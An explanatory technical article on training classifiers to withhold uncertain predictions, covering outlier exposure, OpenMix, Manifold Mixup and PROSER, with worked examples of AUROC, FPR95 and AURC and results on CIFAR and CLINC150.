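# Synthetic outliers made by mixing or swapping learned features, and their use in teaching classifiers to reject uncertain predictions

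## Rejecting uncertain predictions and training on outliers

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a scan to a disease or a shape on the road to "car" or "cyclist". A classifier with a reject option may withhold its answer and pass the case to a person, usually when its confidence score is low. Synthetic outliers can make this score more useful. They are artificial hard cases added to the training data, and training lowers the classifier's confidence on them. One way to make them that takes little computation is to mix or swap features, which are numbers the network has already computed, instead of altering the images, sounds or texts.

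Medical diagnosis is the usual example. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenMix*, want a diagnosis model to hand its input to human experts when its confidence is low. Suppose a model reads 100 scans and gets 10 wrong, and the doctors have time to reread 20. If all 10 errors are among the 20 least confident answers, the doctors see every one. If the errors are scattered at random through the confidence ranking, the doctors see about two. The model's accuracy is 90% in both cases. To choose which scans to reread, the hospital needs confidence scores that rank correct answers above wrong ones. The scores don't also have to be calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of being right.

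### From features to a confidence score

A neural classifier works in two stages. A feature extractor turns the input into a list of numbers, its features or embedding, which summarise whatever helps to tell the classes apart. A much smaller network then turns the features into one raw score per class, the logit. Where there are several kinds of input, or modalities, such as video and audio, each has its own extractor. In the notation of Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, the prediction from M modalities is

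p = softmax(h([E¹, …, Eᴹ])), where Eᵏ = gₖ(xᵏ).

Here xᵏ is the input from modality k, gₖ is the feature extractor for that modality, Eᵏ is the extractor's output, and h is the classifier, which takes the concatenated features from all modalities.

Softmax converts the logits z into probabilities by dividing exp(z_c), for each class c, by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The exponential magnifies differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.67, and doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises it to 0.87, although the order of the classes has not changed. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these probabilities. The rejection rule accepts the answer if the MSP is at least a threshold τ and rejects it otherwise.

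*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made maximum softmax probability (MSP) the standard baseline. It showed that MSP is a misleading estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct, but is still useful for ranking predictions. A network trained to read handwritten digits classified random noise as a digit with 91% confidence on average, and its confidence averaged 86% on real digits that it misread. Yet in a random pair of one correct and one wrong digit prediction, the correct one had the higher MSP 97% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the figure was 87%.

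### Unknown objects and misread objects

Suppose a driving system's classifier has learned three classes: cars, pedestrians and cyclists. If a deer steps onto the road, none of these classes is right, so the only useful output is low confidence, which makes the car slow or stop. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) also use the deer example in *Open-world Machine Learning*. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of the training classes. In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same classes and conditions as the training data.

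If a cyclist gets off and pushes the bicycle, the classifier may answer "pedestrian" even though "cyclist" is one of its known classes. Detecting such errors on known classes is called failure detection, or misclassification detection. It tends to be harder than detecting inputs from a different distribution, because networks are typically more confident about the known objects they misclassify, according to Zhu and colleagues in the OpenMix paper.

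A single threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) will reject some outliers and some misclassified in-distribution inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses separate scores and thresholds to check first whether an input is in-distribution and then, if it is, whether the predicted label can be trusted. A change in training can improve one check while making the other worse. Li, Sha and colleagues trained two copies of a network on CIFAR-100, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at flagging handwritten digits as out-of-distribution, but it scored worse at detecting its own errors.

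### Measuring how well confidence ranks

Papers in this literature often use three measures, and ten predictions are enough to compute all of them. The table sorts ten predictions, seven right and three wrong, by confidence. The last column gives the error rate if the system accepts the prediction in that row and all those above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Accepted | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted |
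|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97 | right | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | right | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | wrong | 4 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 0.88 | right | 5 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 0.80 | right | 6 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 0.74 | right | 7 | 1 | 0.143 |
| 0.65 | wrong | 8 | 2 | 0.250 |
| 0.60 | right | 9 | 2 | 0.222 |
| 0.45 | wrong | 10 | 3 | 0.300 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The 7 correct predictions and 3 errors here form 21 pairs. The error at 0.90 has three correct predictions above it, the error at 0.65 has six and the error at 0.45 has all seven, so the correct prediction has higher confidence in 16 of the 21 pairs and the AUROC is 0.76. Random scores would give 0.5. For OOD detection, AUROC is the chance that a random known input has higher confidence than a random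 unknown one.

FPR95 is the share of wrong predictions that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct ones. With only seven correct predictions, 95% means all seven, so the threshold must drop to 0.60. At that threshold the system also accepts two of the three errors, giving an FPR95 of 67%. On small test sets, a change in one score can shift this measure sharply. If the correct prediction at 0.60 had scored 0.70, the FPR95 would be 33%.

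Some papers turn FPR95 round. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count the anomalies as the positive cases, so their figure is the share of ordinary inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. In the table, catching all three errors means rejecting everything from 0.90 down, including four of the seven correct answers, or 57%. The two versions are not comparable. (AUROC comes out the same whichever side counts as positive.)

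The third measure, AURC, is the area under the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the fraction of predictions that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. A lower AURC is better. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, compute it by averaging the risk over every possible threshold, which here means averaging the last column of the table. The ten values sum to 1.53, so the AURC is 0.153. Papers usually multiply it by 1,000, which would give 153. On real data, their CIFAR-100 network had a risk of about 0.29 when it accepted every prediction and about 0.06 when it rejected the less confident half.

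AURC has a complication that matters for reading results: it depends on accuracy as well as on ranking. Put the three errors of the table at the very bottom, a perfect ranking, and the last three error rates become 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10 while the rest are zero. The AURC is then 0.065, and no confidence score can lower it further, because a system that accepts everything accepts its errors too. For a large test set with overall error rate r, Geifman and colleagues derive this floor with a short integral. Under a perfect ranking the risk stays at zero until coverage reaches 1 − r. Beyond that point, once the system has accepted errors amounting to a fraction x of the whole test set, the risk is x / (1 − r + x), and integrating x from 0 to r gives approximately

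r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The approximation is not close for only ten predictions (it gives 0.050 for the table), but for Geifman and colleagues' 10,000 CIFAR-100 images it gave 0.04800, and the exact floor was 0.04802. For small r the floor is roughly r²/2, so it drops quickly as a classifier improves, from 0.0215 at an error rate of 20% to 0.0052 at 10% and 0.0013 at 5%. They therefore subtract the floor and report the remainder as excess AURC, or E-AURC.

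The OpenMix paper, one of the few to report both AURC and excess AURC, shows how much accuracy can affect AURC. OpenMix is a training method that mixes training images with outlier images. On CIFAR-100, with a VGG-16-type network, AURC fell by about 40 points, from 113.2 for plain MSP to 73.4 for OpenMix, but excess AURC fell only from 51.9 to 36.4. About 24 of the 40 points thus came from the classifier making fewer mistakes, which reduced the lowest AURC it could achieve. AUROC rose by only 1.6 points. The MSP figures come from an earlier publication, so differences in training may account for part of the accuracy gap. A lower AURC alone does not establish that a classifier has become better at separating its wrong answers from its correct ones. The AURC of Li and colleagues' CutMix network got worse even though its accuracy improved, so its ranking of predictions must have deteriorated.

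### Outlier exposure

Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which is −log p_y for an input whose true class is y. It pushes the probability of the right class towards 1 on every training example, and it puts no direct constraint on the output for a deer. Outlier exposure supplies the missing constraint. Hendrycks and colleagues collected a second set of inputs that belong to none of the classes and trained on both sets at once. With C classes, the loss is

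average over training data of [−log p_y(x)] + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/C) Σ_c log p_c(x′)].

The second bracket is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/C, and the classifier's prediction on the outlier x′. It is smallest when the prediction is uniform. With three classes, it is ln 3, or 1.10, for a uniform prediction and 2.03 for a prediction of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, so training lowers the MSP, the top predicted probability, on outliers. The weight λ sets how much this term counts relative to ordinary classification. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, values they chose so that accuracy would barely fall.

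For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs scraped from the web. The researchers first removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. Ten more passes over the training data were enough for networks that had already learned their classes. The test outliers came from other datasets. On these, FPR95 in the reversed sense fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for the ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at flagging emojis. This transfer to new kinds of outlier makes the method useful, because nobody can list in advance everything that might appear on a road.

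The choice of outliers mattered a good deal. Using CIFAR-10 images as outliers barely improved OOD detection for the CIFAR-100 classifier, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety. Adding noise to ordinary images also failed, because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. They also tried training the network to assign outliers to an extra "reject" class instead of the uniform distribution, and found this less competitive for OOD detection. All of these results concern inputs from outside the training classes. For misclassified inputs from known classes, the same loss can make detection worse, as Zhu and colleagues found in the OpenMix experiments.

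### Why make outliers, and why from features

Real outliers have to be scraped, curated or downloaded, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out. This is tedious for single photographs and may be impossible for paired modalities. Training a model for a car with a camera and a LiDAR (a laser scanner that returns a 3D point cloud) would require outliers that both sensors recorded in the same scene at the same moment. Such collections are often unavailable, according to *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025).

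Editing existing data has the same pairing problem. Earlier work on images did roughly the equivalent of cutting a deer out of one photograph and pasting it into another. With paired inputs, the point cloud also needs a deer at the right distance, with the points behind it removed. The 2025 paper calls this approach impractical for such inputs.

This difficulty goes away in feature space, because the extractors have already turned the photograph and the point cloud into arrays of numbers. The same array operation works equally well on features from video with optical flow (the motion of each pixel between frames) or video with audio. Because the operation is applied after feature extraction, creating an outlier doesn't require running the extractors again. The 2025 and 2026 papers come from one group, which has built two methods that work this way: Feature Mixing, which swaps scattered feature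 dimensions between modalities to imitate unknown classes, and Multimodal Feature Swapping, which swaps contiguous blocks to imitate errors.

The time saved depends on the operation, though. In the 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues timed how long four feature-based methods each took to produce 2,048 outliers, with 4,352 numbers per outlier. Feature Mixing took 0.058 seconds, and Mixup, which averages the features of two examples, took 0.038 seconds. NP-Mix, which first looks up neighbouring classes, took 0.545 seconds. VOS, which samples from the unlikely regions of each class's feature distribution, took 152 seconds.

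Synthetic outliers that are easy to make are of little use if they don't help a classifier recognize real unknown inputs, and the original outlier exposure experiments give some reason to doubt that they do. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier alongside a generative adversarial network, which produced artificial images near the boundaries between classes. AUROC for unknown inputs rose from 88.1% to 89.6%, but FPR95 got worse. Fine-tuning the same network on real, varied outliers raised the AUROC to 97.2%. The test used whole images made with 2018 generators, so it does not settle whether altered features would work better. However, altered features may not match anything a real scene would produce.

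## Why ordinary outliers can make errors harder to detect

Training on real, varied outliers helps a classifier recognise unknown inputs, but it can make the classifier's errors harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues found this while looking for ways to use outliers to detect misclassifications, and they designed OpenMix in response. This training, called outlier exposure, lowers confidence on correct predictions as well as on outliers, so correct and incorrect predictions get more similar confidence scores.

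### Testing outlier exposure on errors

Zhu and colleagues trained three image networks (ResNet110, WideResNet and DenseNet) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, first with the ordinary loss and again with outlier exposure. The outliers came from 300,000 natural photographs that show none of the CIFAR classes. The researchers then measured how well MSP separated correct predictions from errors, and known inputs from six sets of unknown images, including textures, scenes and house numbers. Each cell below gives the percentage for ordinary training, then for outlier exposure.

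| Data and network | AUROC, errors | FPR95, errors | AUROC, unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.1 → 90.0 | 43.3 → 46.9 | 89.9 → 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.1 → 93.1 | 30.2 → 38.8 | 92.3 → 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.1 → 91.4 | 38.6 → 45.9 | 91.6 → 98.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.9 → 83.8 | 65.7 → 71.1 | 74.2 → 86.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 88.5 → 86.4 | 56.6 → 63.0 | 78.0 → 90.1 |
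| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.2 → 84.3 | 62.8 → 70.4 | 76.8 → 88.5 |

Detection of unknown classes improved in every comparison, by 6 to 12 points of AUROC. Error detection worsened more clearly on CIFAR-100, where AUROC fell by one to two points on all three networks, more than it varied between training runs. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell clearly only for DenseNet, and the differences for the other two networks were well within the variation between runs. FPR95 for errors got worse in all six comparisons.

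Zhu and colleagues also tracked a WideResNet during training on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure made its average confidence on correct predictions much lower. Its AUROC for detecting errors stayed below the ordinary network's throughout training, although the final averages differ by only 0.05 points.

Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy somewhat, which by itself would raise AURC. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore helps by also reporting excess AURC, which subtracts the lowest AURC possible at a given accuracy. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, AURC rose from 46.8 to 58.1 and excess AURC from 27.0 to 34.3, so about two thirds of the increase remains after this subtraction. On CIFAR-10, however, the area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors improved slightly on all three networks. This area tends to grow when there are more errors to find,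 and errors did increase (from 5.7% to 6.2% with ResNet110), so the improvement is weak evidence of better ranking.

The 2024 paper has the same four authors as the OpenMix paper and repeats its figures for outlier exposure, so it isn't a replication. Evidence from outside the group is less direct. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), training a ResNet-18 with outlier exposure improved detection of most kinds of unknown class but cut accuracy by over 10% on inputs from known classes whose appearance had changed (covariate shifts). The experiment measured accuracy, not the ranking of errors, but it suggests that a network trained to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs may also become uncertain about some it should recognise.

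### How the ranking gets worse

The following made-up scores for ten inputs improve OOD detection while making failure detection worse.

| Input | Confidence, ordinary training | Confidence, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Known, answer right | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Known, answer right | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Known, answer right | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Known, answer right | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Known, answer wrong | 0.85 | 0.78 |
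| Known, answer wrong | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Unknown | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Unknown | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Unknown | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Of the 24 pairs of one known and one unknown input, the known input has the higher confidence in 18 before outlier exposure and in 23 after, so AUROC for OOD detection rises from 0.75 to 0.96. Of the 8 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in 7 before exposure and in 6 after, so AUROC for failure detection falls from 0.88 to 0.75.

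Lower confidence alone would not make errors harder to detect. If training subtracted 0.1 from every score, the order would stay the same and so would both AUROCs. In the table, confidence falls by an average of 0.13 for right answers but less than 0.05 for wrong ones, and this difference damages the ranking. Zhu and colleagues ran a related check with temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one constant. Even when they chose the constant on the test set, AUROC for errors changed by less than a quarter of a point.

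The 2024 paper also gives a more basic reason for the conflict, which is that the two tasks have different ideal rejection rules. Suppose a rejection costs c and an accepted error costs 1. Accepting an input x then has an expected cost of 1 − max P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the true probability of class y. It is worth accepting x only if this cost is no more than c, which gives Chow's rule:

accept if max P(y|x) ≥ 1 − c.

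For unknown inputs, the probabilities of the individual classes drop out. If a fraction π of all inputs are known, the best rule compares how common x is among known and unknown inputs:

accept if p(x|known) / p(x|unknown) > (1 − π) / π.

Suppose two equally common classes have a single feature, normally distributed with a mean of −2 for one class and 2 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. An input at 0 is not unusual, because the density of known inputs there is still 27% of the density at 2, but both classes are equally likely there, so any classifier will be wrong half the time. At 6, the density is only 0.03% of that at 2, so the input may well belong to neither class. Yet if it does belong to one of them, the probability that it is the class centered at 2 is practically 1. MSP is therefore suited to rejecting the input at 0 but would accept the one at 6.

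Zhu and colleagues argue that outlier exposure works much like training a two-way classifier to separate known inputs from unknown ones. Such a classifier should score the input at 0 as known, along with the easy cases. In practice, detecting errors and detecting unknown inputs overlap considerably because some unknown inputs also fall between the classes, which is why MSP is a reasonable baseline for both.

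In the OpenMix paper, Zhu and colleagues looked for signs of the conflict in the features by dividing the average distance between examples of the same class by the average distance between class centres. Outlier exposure lowered this ratio, which means the classes formed tighter clusters relative to the gaps between them. Tighter clusters leave more room for unknown inputs to fall outside them. However, a cyclist misclassified as a pedestrian is already close to the pedestrian cluster, and compressing the clusters can remove the differences that marked it as doubtful. The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove that the compression causes the worse ranking.

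### OpenMix

OpenMix changes both the outliers and their labels. For each batch of training images it draws an equal number of outlier photographs and blends them in pairs, pixel by pixel:

x̌ = λx + (1 − λ)x̃.

Here x is the training image, x̃ is the outlier and λ is the training image's share of the blend. The method draws λ at random from a Beta(10, 10) distribution, which mostly gives values between 0.3 and 0.7. The classifier has C ordinary outputs and one more, the outlier class, for "none of these". The blend's label gives λ to the true class of the training image and 1 − λ to the outlier class. If an image is 60% cyclist and 40% unrelated photograph, its label is 0.6 "cyclist" and 0.4 "outlier". The loss on the blend is

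−λ log p_y(x̌) − (1 − λ) log p_{C+1}(x̌),

where y is the true class. Training adds this, with a weight of 1 in the CIFAR experiments, to the ordinary cross-entropy on unblended images. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the label, here 0.6 and 0.4. Ordinary images keep their full label, so nothing in the loss directly asks for less confidence on them.

At test time, OpenMix scores only the C original classes and uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) over them as the confidence, so it never predicts the outlier class, even if that class has the largest output.

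Zhu and colleagues do not specify whether the softmax at this point includes the outlier class's logit, which affects the confidence score. Suppose the logits are 3, 1 and 0 for three known classes and 2 for the outlier class. The top known class gets 0.64 if the softmax includes all four logits and 0.84 if it includes only the three known classes. A high outlier logit reduces confidence directly if it is included, but if it is left out, the outlier class can affect confidence only through what the network learned in training.

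In the 2023 results, OpenMix separated errors from correct predictions better than ordinary training on both datasets and all three networks. With WideResNet on CIFAR-10, AUROC for detecting errors rose from 93.1% to 94.8%, AURC fell from 4.8 to 2.3, and FPR95 fell from 30.2% to 22.1%, the largest drop for any of the networks. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points and FPR95 fell by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Accuracy also rose by about two points, which again explains part of the fall in AURC (about 7 of the 15 points with ResNet110).

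OpenMix also improved detection of unknown classes, though by less than outlier exposure. For WideResNet on CIFAR-10, AUROC for unknown inputs was 92.3% with ordinary training, 96.9% with OpenMix and 98.6% with outlier exposure. A system that mainly has to recognise unknown objects would do better with outlier exposure.

The effect was larger on degraded images. Zhu and colleagues tested the same networks on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather, at five levels of severity. WideResNet's AUROC for detecting errors rose from 83.3% to 90.4%, and its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 88.3%. The accuracy gain suggests that the blends probably also worked as ordinary data augmentation, by exposing the network to cluttered versions of its classes.

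### Blending training images with each other

OpenMix's blending step comes from mixup, an older technique that uses no outside images. Mixup blends two training images and splits the label between their classes in the same proportions, so a blend of 70% cyclist and 30% car is labeled 0.7 "cyclist" and 0.3 "car". The network trains on these blends instead of the original images. RegMixup, a 2022 variant, keeps the ordinary loss on unblended images and adds the mixup loss to it.

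Mixup can improve calibration, but Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that better calibrated scores are often no better at exposing errors. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.1 to 3.0 percentage points, but it also lowered AUROC for errors from 90.8% to 86.9%. Label smoothing, which moves a little of every label from the true class to the others, lowered AUROC to 81.9%. Both methods improved calibration overall while making correct predictions underconfident. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

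The OpenMix paper compares all four kinds of training. The CIFAR-10 results, in the order ResNet110, WideResNet and DenseNet, were as follows.

| Training | AUROC for errors (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 / 93.1 / 93.1 | 94.3 / 95.9 / 94.8 |
| Mixup | 86.2 / 90.8 / 89.9 | 94.7 / 96.7 / 94.9 |
| RegMixup | 89.4 / 92.3 / 92.0 | 95.1 / 97.1 / 95.5 |
| OpenMix | 92.1 / 94.8 / 93.6 | 95.0 / 97.2 / 95.5 |

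Mixup made the networks slightly more accurate but worse at ranking their answers by confidence. Its FPR95 was still a little better than with ordinary training on all three networks. Both results are possible if slightly more errors fall below that threshold but the remaining errors rank higher, among the most confident correct answers, where a user would be least likely to check them.

On CIFAR-100, whether mixup appears to help can depend on the measure. With ResNet110, mixup improved AURC from 89.1 to 87.4 but worsened excess AURC from 49.7 to 53.4. The network made fewer errors, but its confidence scores were less useful for detecting those that remained.

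RegMixup is the closest comparison for OpenMix. Both keep the ordinary loss and draw their blending shares from the same distribution. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 are nearly identical, but OpenMix's AUROC is 1.6 to 2.7 points higher. Unlike RegMixup, OpenMix blends in outside images and gives their share of the label to a separate class. It also trains on 300,000 extra photographs, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the label and how much from more varied data.

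### Improving failure detection without outliers

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* also proposes FMFP, a method that improves failure detection without outliers by training the network toward flat minima, which are settings of its weights where small changes barely affect the loss. In the OpenMix paper's comparison, FMFP reached an AUROC of 95.7% for WideResNet on CIFAR-10, higher than OpenMix's 94.8%. Adding OpenMix to FMFP raised AUROC only to 95.9%, but cut FPR95 from 25.2% to 18.8%.

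FMFP addresses a kind of overfitting in which the ranking of errors starts to get worse during training while accuracy is still improving. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Limits of Reliable Prediction via Generated Data*, addressed the same problem by adding data from generative models to the training set. They report that a large quantity of generated data eliminated this overfitting and sometimes made ResNet-18, a fairly small network, competitive with a vision transformer pre-trained on a large real dataset. Because the generated data serve as further training examples, the method needs no outlier class or uncertain labels. It needs a good generator and many more examples, whereas OpenMix makes its blends during training.

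Li and colleagues take a combined approach with SURE+, a classifier that brings together techniques from OOD detection and failure detection.

### What an outlier needs to teach about errors

An outlier used to teach a classifier about its errors has to lie near the real classes, which a photograph of something unrelated usually doesn't, and its label has to reflect how near it is. Zhu and colleagues tested these two requirements by removing parts of OpenMix. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, ordinary training had an AUROC of 90.1%. Adding unblended outlier photographs, all assigned to the outlier class, raised it to 91.2%. On the other networks and on CIFAR-100, the same change moved AUROC by less than a point in either direction, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about two points.

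Blending without the outlier class was worse than using no outliers at all. In this version, the label still gave λ to the true class but spread the rest evenly over all the known classes, as outlier exposure does. AUROC fell to 87.1%, and FPR95 rose from 43.3% to 61.8%. The full method, which used the same kind of blend but gave the rest to the outlier class, reached 92.1% and 39.6%. The other two networks showed the same pattern, so training on outliers near the known data is of little use if their labels are wrong.

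Even for OOD detection, uniform labels may not be the best choice. *AOE* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that they soften predictions too much and erase useful differences between outliers. It proposes labelling each outlier with the network's own prediction, smoothed by a learned temperature, which keeps some information about which known classes the outlier resembles. The argument covers only unknown inputs, so it does not establish that such labels would help detect errors.

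Outliers can also be too close to the training images. When Zhu and colleagues increased the training image's share of the blends, the benefit first grew and then shrank. A blend that is almost entirely an image of a cyclist still shows a cyclist, and training the network to give it low confidence would bring back the original problem. Strong blends, with random shares around one half, gave an FPR95 of 39.6% and accuracy of 95.0%, compared with 46.7% and 92.8% for weak blends, whose shares were mostly close to 0 or 1. AUROC hardly differed.

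Even blending training images with random noise gave OpenMix a notable improvement, although real photographs worked better. When Zhu and colleagues replaced pixel blending with Manifold Mixup, which blends features inside the network, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 92.5% instead of 92.1%.

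## Mixing the features of different training examples

Manifold Mixup blends the features of two training examples partway through a network. The blend is an extra training example if it is given the labels of both, or a synthetic outlier if it is labeled "none of these". Mixing does not prevent an outlier from falling among the features of a real class, where it can mislead the classifier.

### Manifold Mixup

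Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, were trying to make classifiers more accurate, not to make outliers. For each batch, their method picks one layer at random, runs the examples up to that layer and pairs each with another example from the batch. If the pair has features z₁ and z₂ there, the blend is

z = λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂.

The mixing weight λ is drawn from a Beta distribution. The remaining layers process the mixed features, and the examples' labels are mixed in the same proportions, as in ordinary mixup. Training adjusts the layers both before and after the mixing step, so the network can learn features that mix well.

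With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 4.8% with ordinary training, 3.8% with mixup on pixels and 3.0% with Manifold Mixup. On CIFAR-100, the error rates were 24.0%, 22.1% and 20.3%. In a small two-dimensional test, ordinary training left the network very confident everywhere, even at features far from those of any real input. Manifold Mixup produced a broad band of low confidence between the classes, which a classifier needs to reject unknown inputs.

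The method also makes the features of each class more compact. Verma and colleagues used a sum of singular values to measure how much the features of handwritten digits varied within a class, leaving out each class's main direction of variation. This sum fell by 48% with Manifold Mixup and by 15% with pixel mixup. As with outlier exposure, greater compactness could help a classifier detect unknown inputs but make its errors harder to detect.

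### Where a blend lands

Suppose the features have two dimensions. Cars are centred at (0, 0), cyclists at (4, 0) and pedestrians at (2, 3), and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The midpoint between an average car and an average cyclist is (2, 0), which is four standard deviations from the centres of those two classes and six from the centre of the pedestrians. Hardly any real example has these features, so it is reasonable to label the midpoint an outlier.

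If the pedestrians are instead at (2, 0), the midpoint of a car and a cyclist has the features of a typical pedestrian. If the method labels that midpoint as an outlier, the network is trained to classify the same features as "pedestrian" when they come from a real pedestrian and as "none of these" when they come from a blend. This is the intrusion problem, and it is likely to lower the network's confidence on real pedestrians.

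The distribution of λ also affects how many blends land on existing classes. Suppose a blend lands on a class if it is within two standard deviations of the centre. When λ is uniform between 0 and 1, half of the blends of an average car and an average cyclist land on the cars or cyclists. A Beta(2, 2) distribution, which favours middle values, reduces this to 31%, and Beta(10, 10) reduces it to 2%. But if the pedestrians are at (2, 0), all the remaining blends land on them, so switching from uniform to Beta(10, 10) raises the share that land on pedestrians from 50% to 98%.

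More dimensions make intrusion easier to avoid. If three classes lie on a line, one has to be in the middle, but on a plane they can form a triangle, so that the midpoint between any two classes doesn't touch the third. More generally, C classes can be equally far apart in C − 1 dimensions. Verma and colleagues prove that the Manifold Mixup loss can fall to zero with at least C − 1 dimensions and an idealised network that can compute any features. Two pairs of examples may at first produce the same blend with different labels, say 50% cyclist from one pair and 95% from the other, but the network can remove the conflict by rearranging its features.

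Labeling blends as outliers might similarly push the pedestrians' features away from the blends. But the proof covers only blends that share the labels of their source examples, and some real classes may be hard to separate. For example, a person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist.

### Giving blends to an outlier class

Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, turned feature blends into outliers with a method called PROSER. It starts from a trained image classifier and adds an outlier class. It then mixes examples at a middle layer, pairing only examples from different classes and drawing λ from Beta(2, 2). The later layers process the blend z, and its loss is

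−log p_{C+1}(z).

A blend of 70% cyclist and 30% car therefore counts entirely as an outlier.

PROSER also trains the outlier class on ordinary images. For each image, it removes the true class from the network's output and trains the network to choose the outlier class from those that remain, so that the outlier class scores second to the true class. When an image belongs to no known class, such as a deer if the network wasn't trained on deer, the outlier class should score highest. The published version has five outlier outputs and uses whichever is highest. After training, it adds a constant to this output, chosen so that the system still accepts 95% of known validation images.

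Zhou and colleagues tested PROSER with six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown. Its AUROC for detecting unknown images was 89.1%, compared with 67.7% for MSP and 83.1% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers. Accuracy on known classes barely changed, at 92.6% instead of 92.8%. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, the blends and the runner-up training each helped, and using both worked best.

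Zhou and colleagues found that the mixing weights made a clear difference on CIFAR-100 with 15 known and 15 unknown classes. They measured macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each class and averages over the classes, counting all unknowns as one class. Macro F1 was 63.0 with weights drawn from Beta(0.4, 0.4), which produces mostly blends close to one parent, and 70.7 with Beta(2, 2). They had expected this, reasoning that a point right beside a known class is unlikely to be a new class.

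Zhou and colleagues call intrusion a potentially fatal problem for blends of pixels, but argue that feature blends avoid it because training can rearrange the features. They cite Verma and colleagues as having proved that Manifold Mixup moves the decision boundary away from the data in all directions. The 2018 paper claims this only for some directions, and bases the claim on experiments rather than a proof. PROSER doesn't check whether a blend has landed on a third class.

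*Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to text. Its classifier sorts requests to a dialogue system by intent, meaning what the user wants, and has to detect requests that fit none of its intents. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns each sentence into 768 features. The method blends these final features for two random sentences with different intents, using a mixing weight λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and assigns the blend to the outlier class.

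Mixing weights drawn uniformly at random produce many blends that closely resemble one of the two original examples. Zhou and colleagues avoid such blends, but Zhan and colleagues want them because they expect the hardest outliers to sharpen the boundaries between intents. Zhan and colleagues also add real sentences from unrelated datasets, such as film reviews, to the outlier class. A training batch has roughly four times as many blends as sentences with known intents, and about as many unrelated sentences as known ones. At test time, the system rejects a request when the outlier class has the highest score, so it needs no threshold.

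The table shows accuracy on CLINC150, a set of requests with 150 intents. Rejecting an unknown request counts as a correct answer. The strongest competing method trains an ordinary classifier and then applies a separate outlier detector to its features.

| Intents known in training | Strongest rival | Blends only | Unrelated sentences only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76.5 | 82.0 | 37.6 | 88.4 |
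| 50% | 82.5 | 83.1 | 48.6 | 88.3 |
| 75% | 86.3 | 84.2 | 69.6 | 88.1 |

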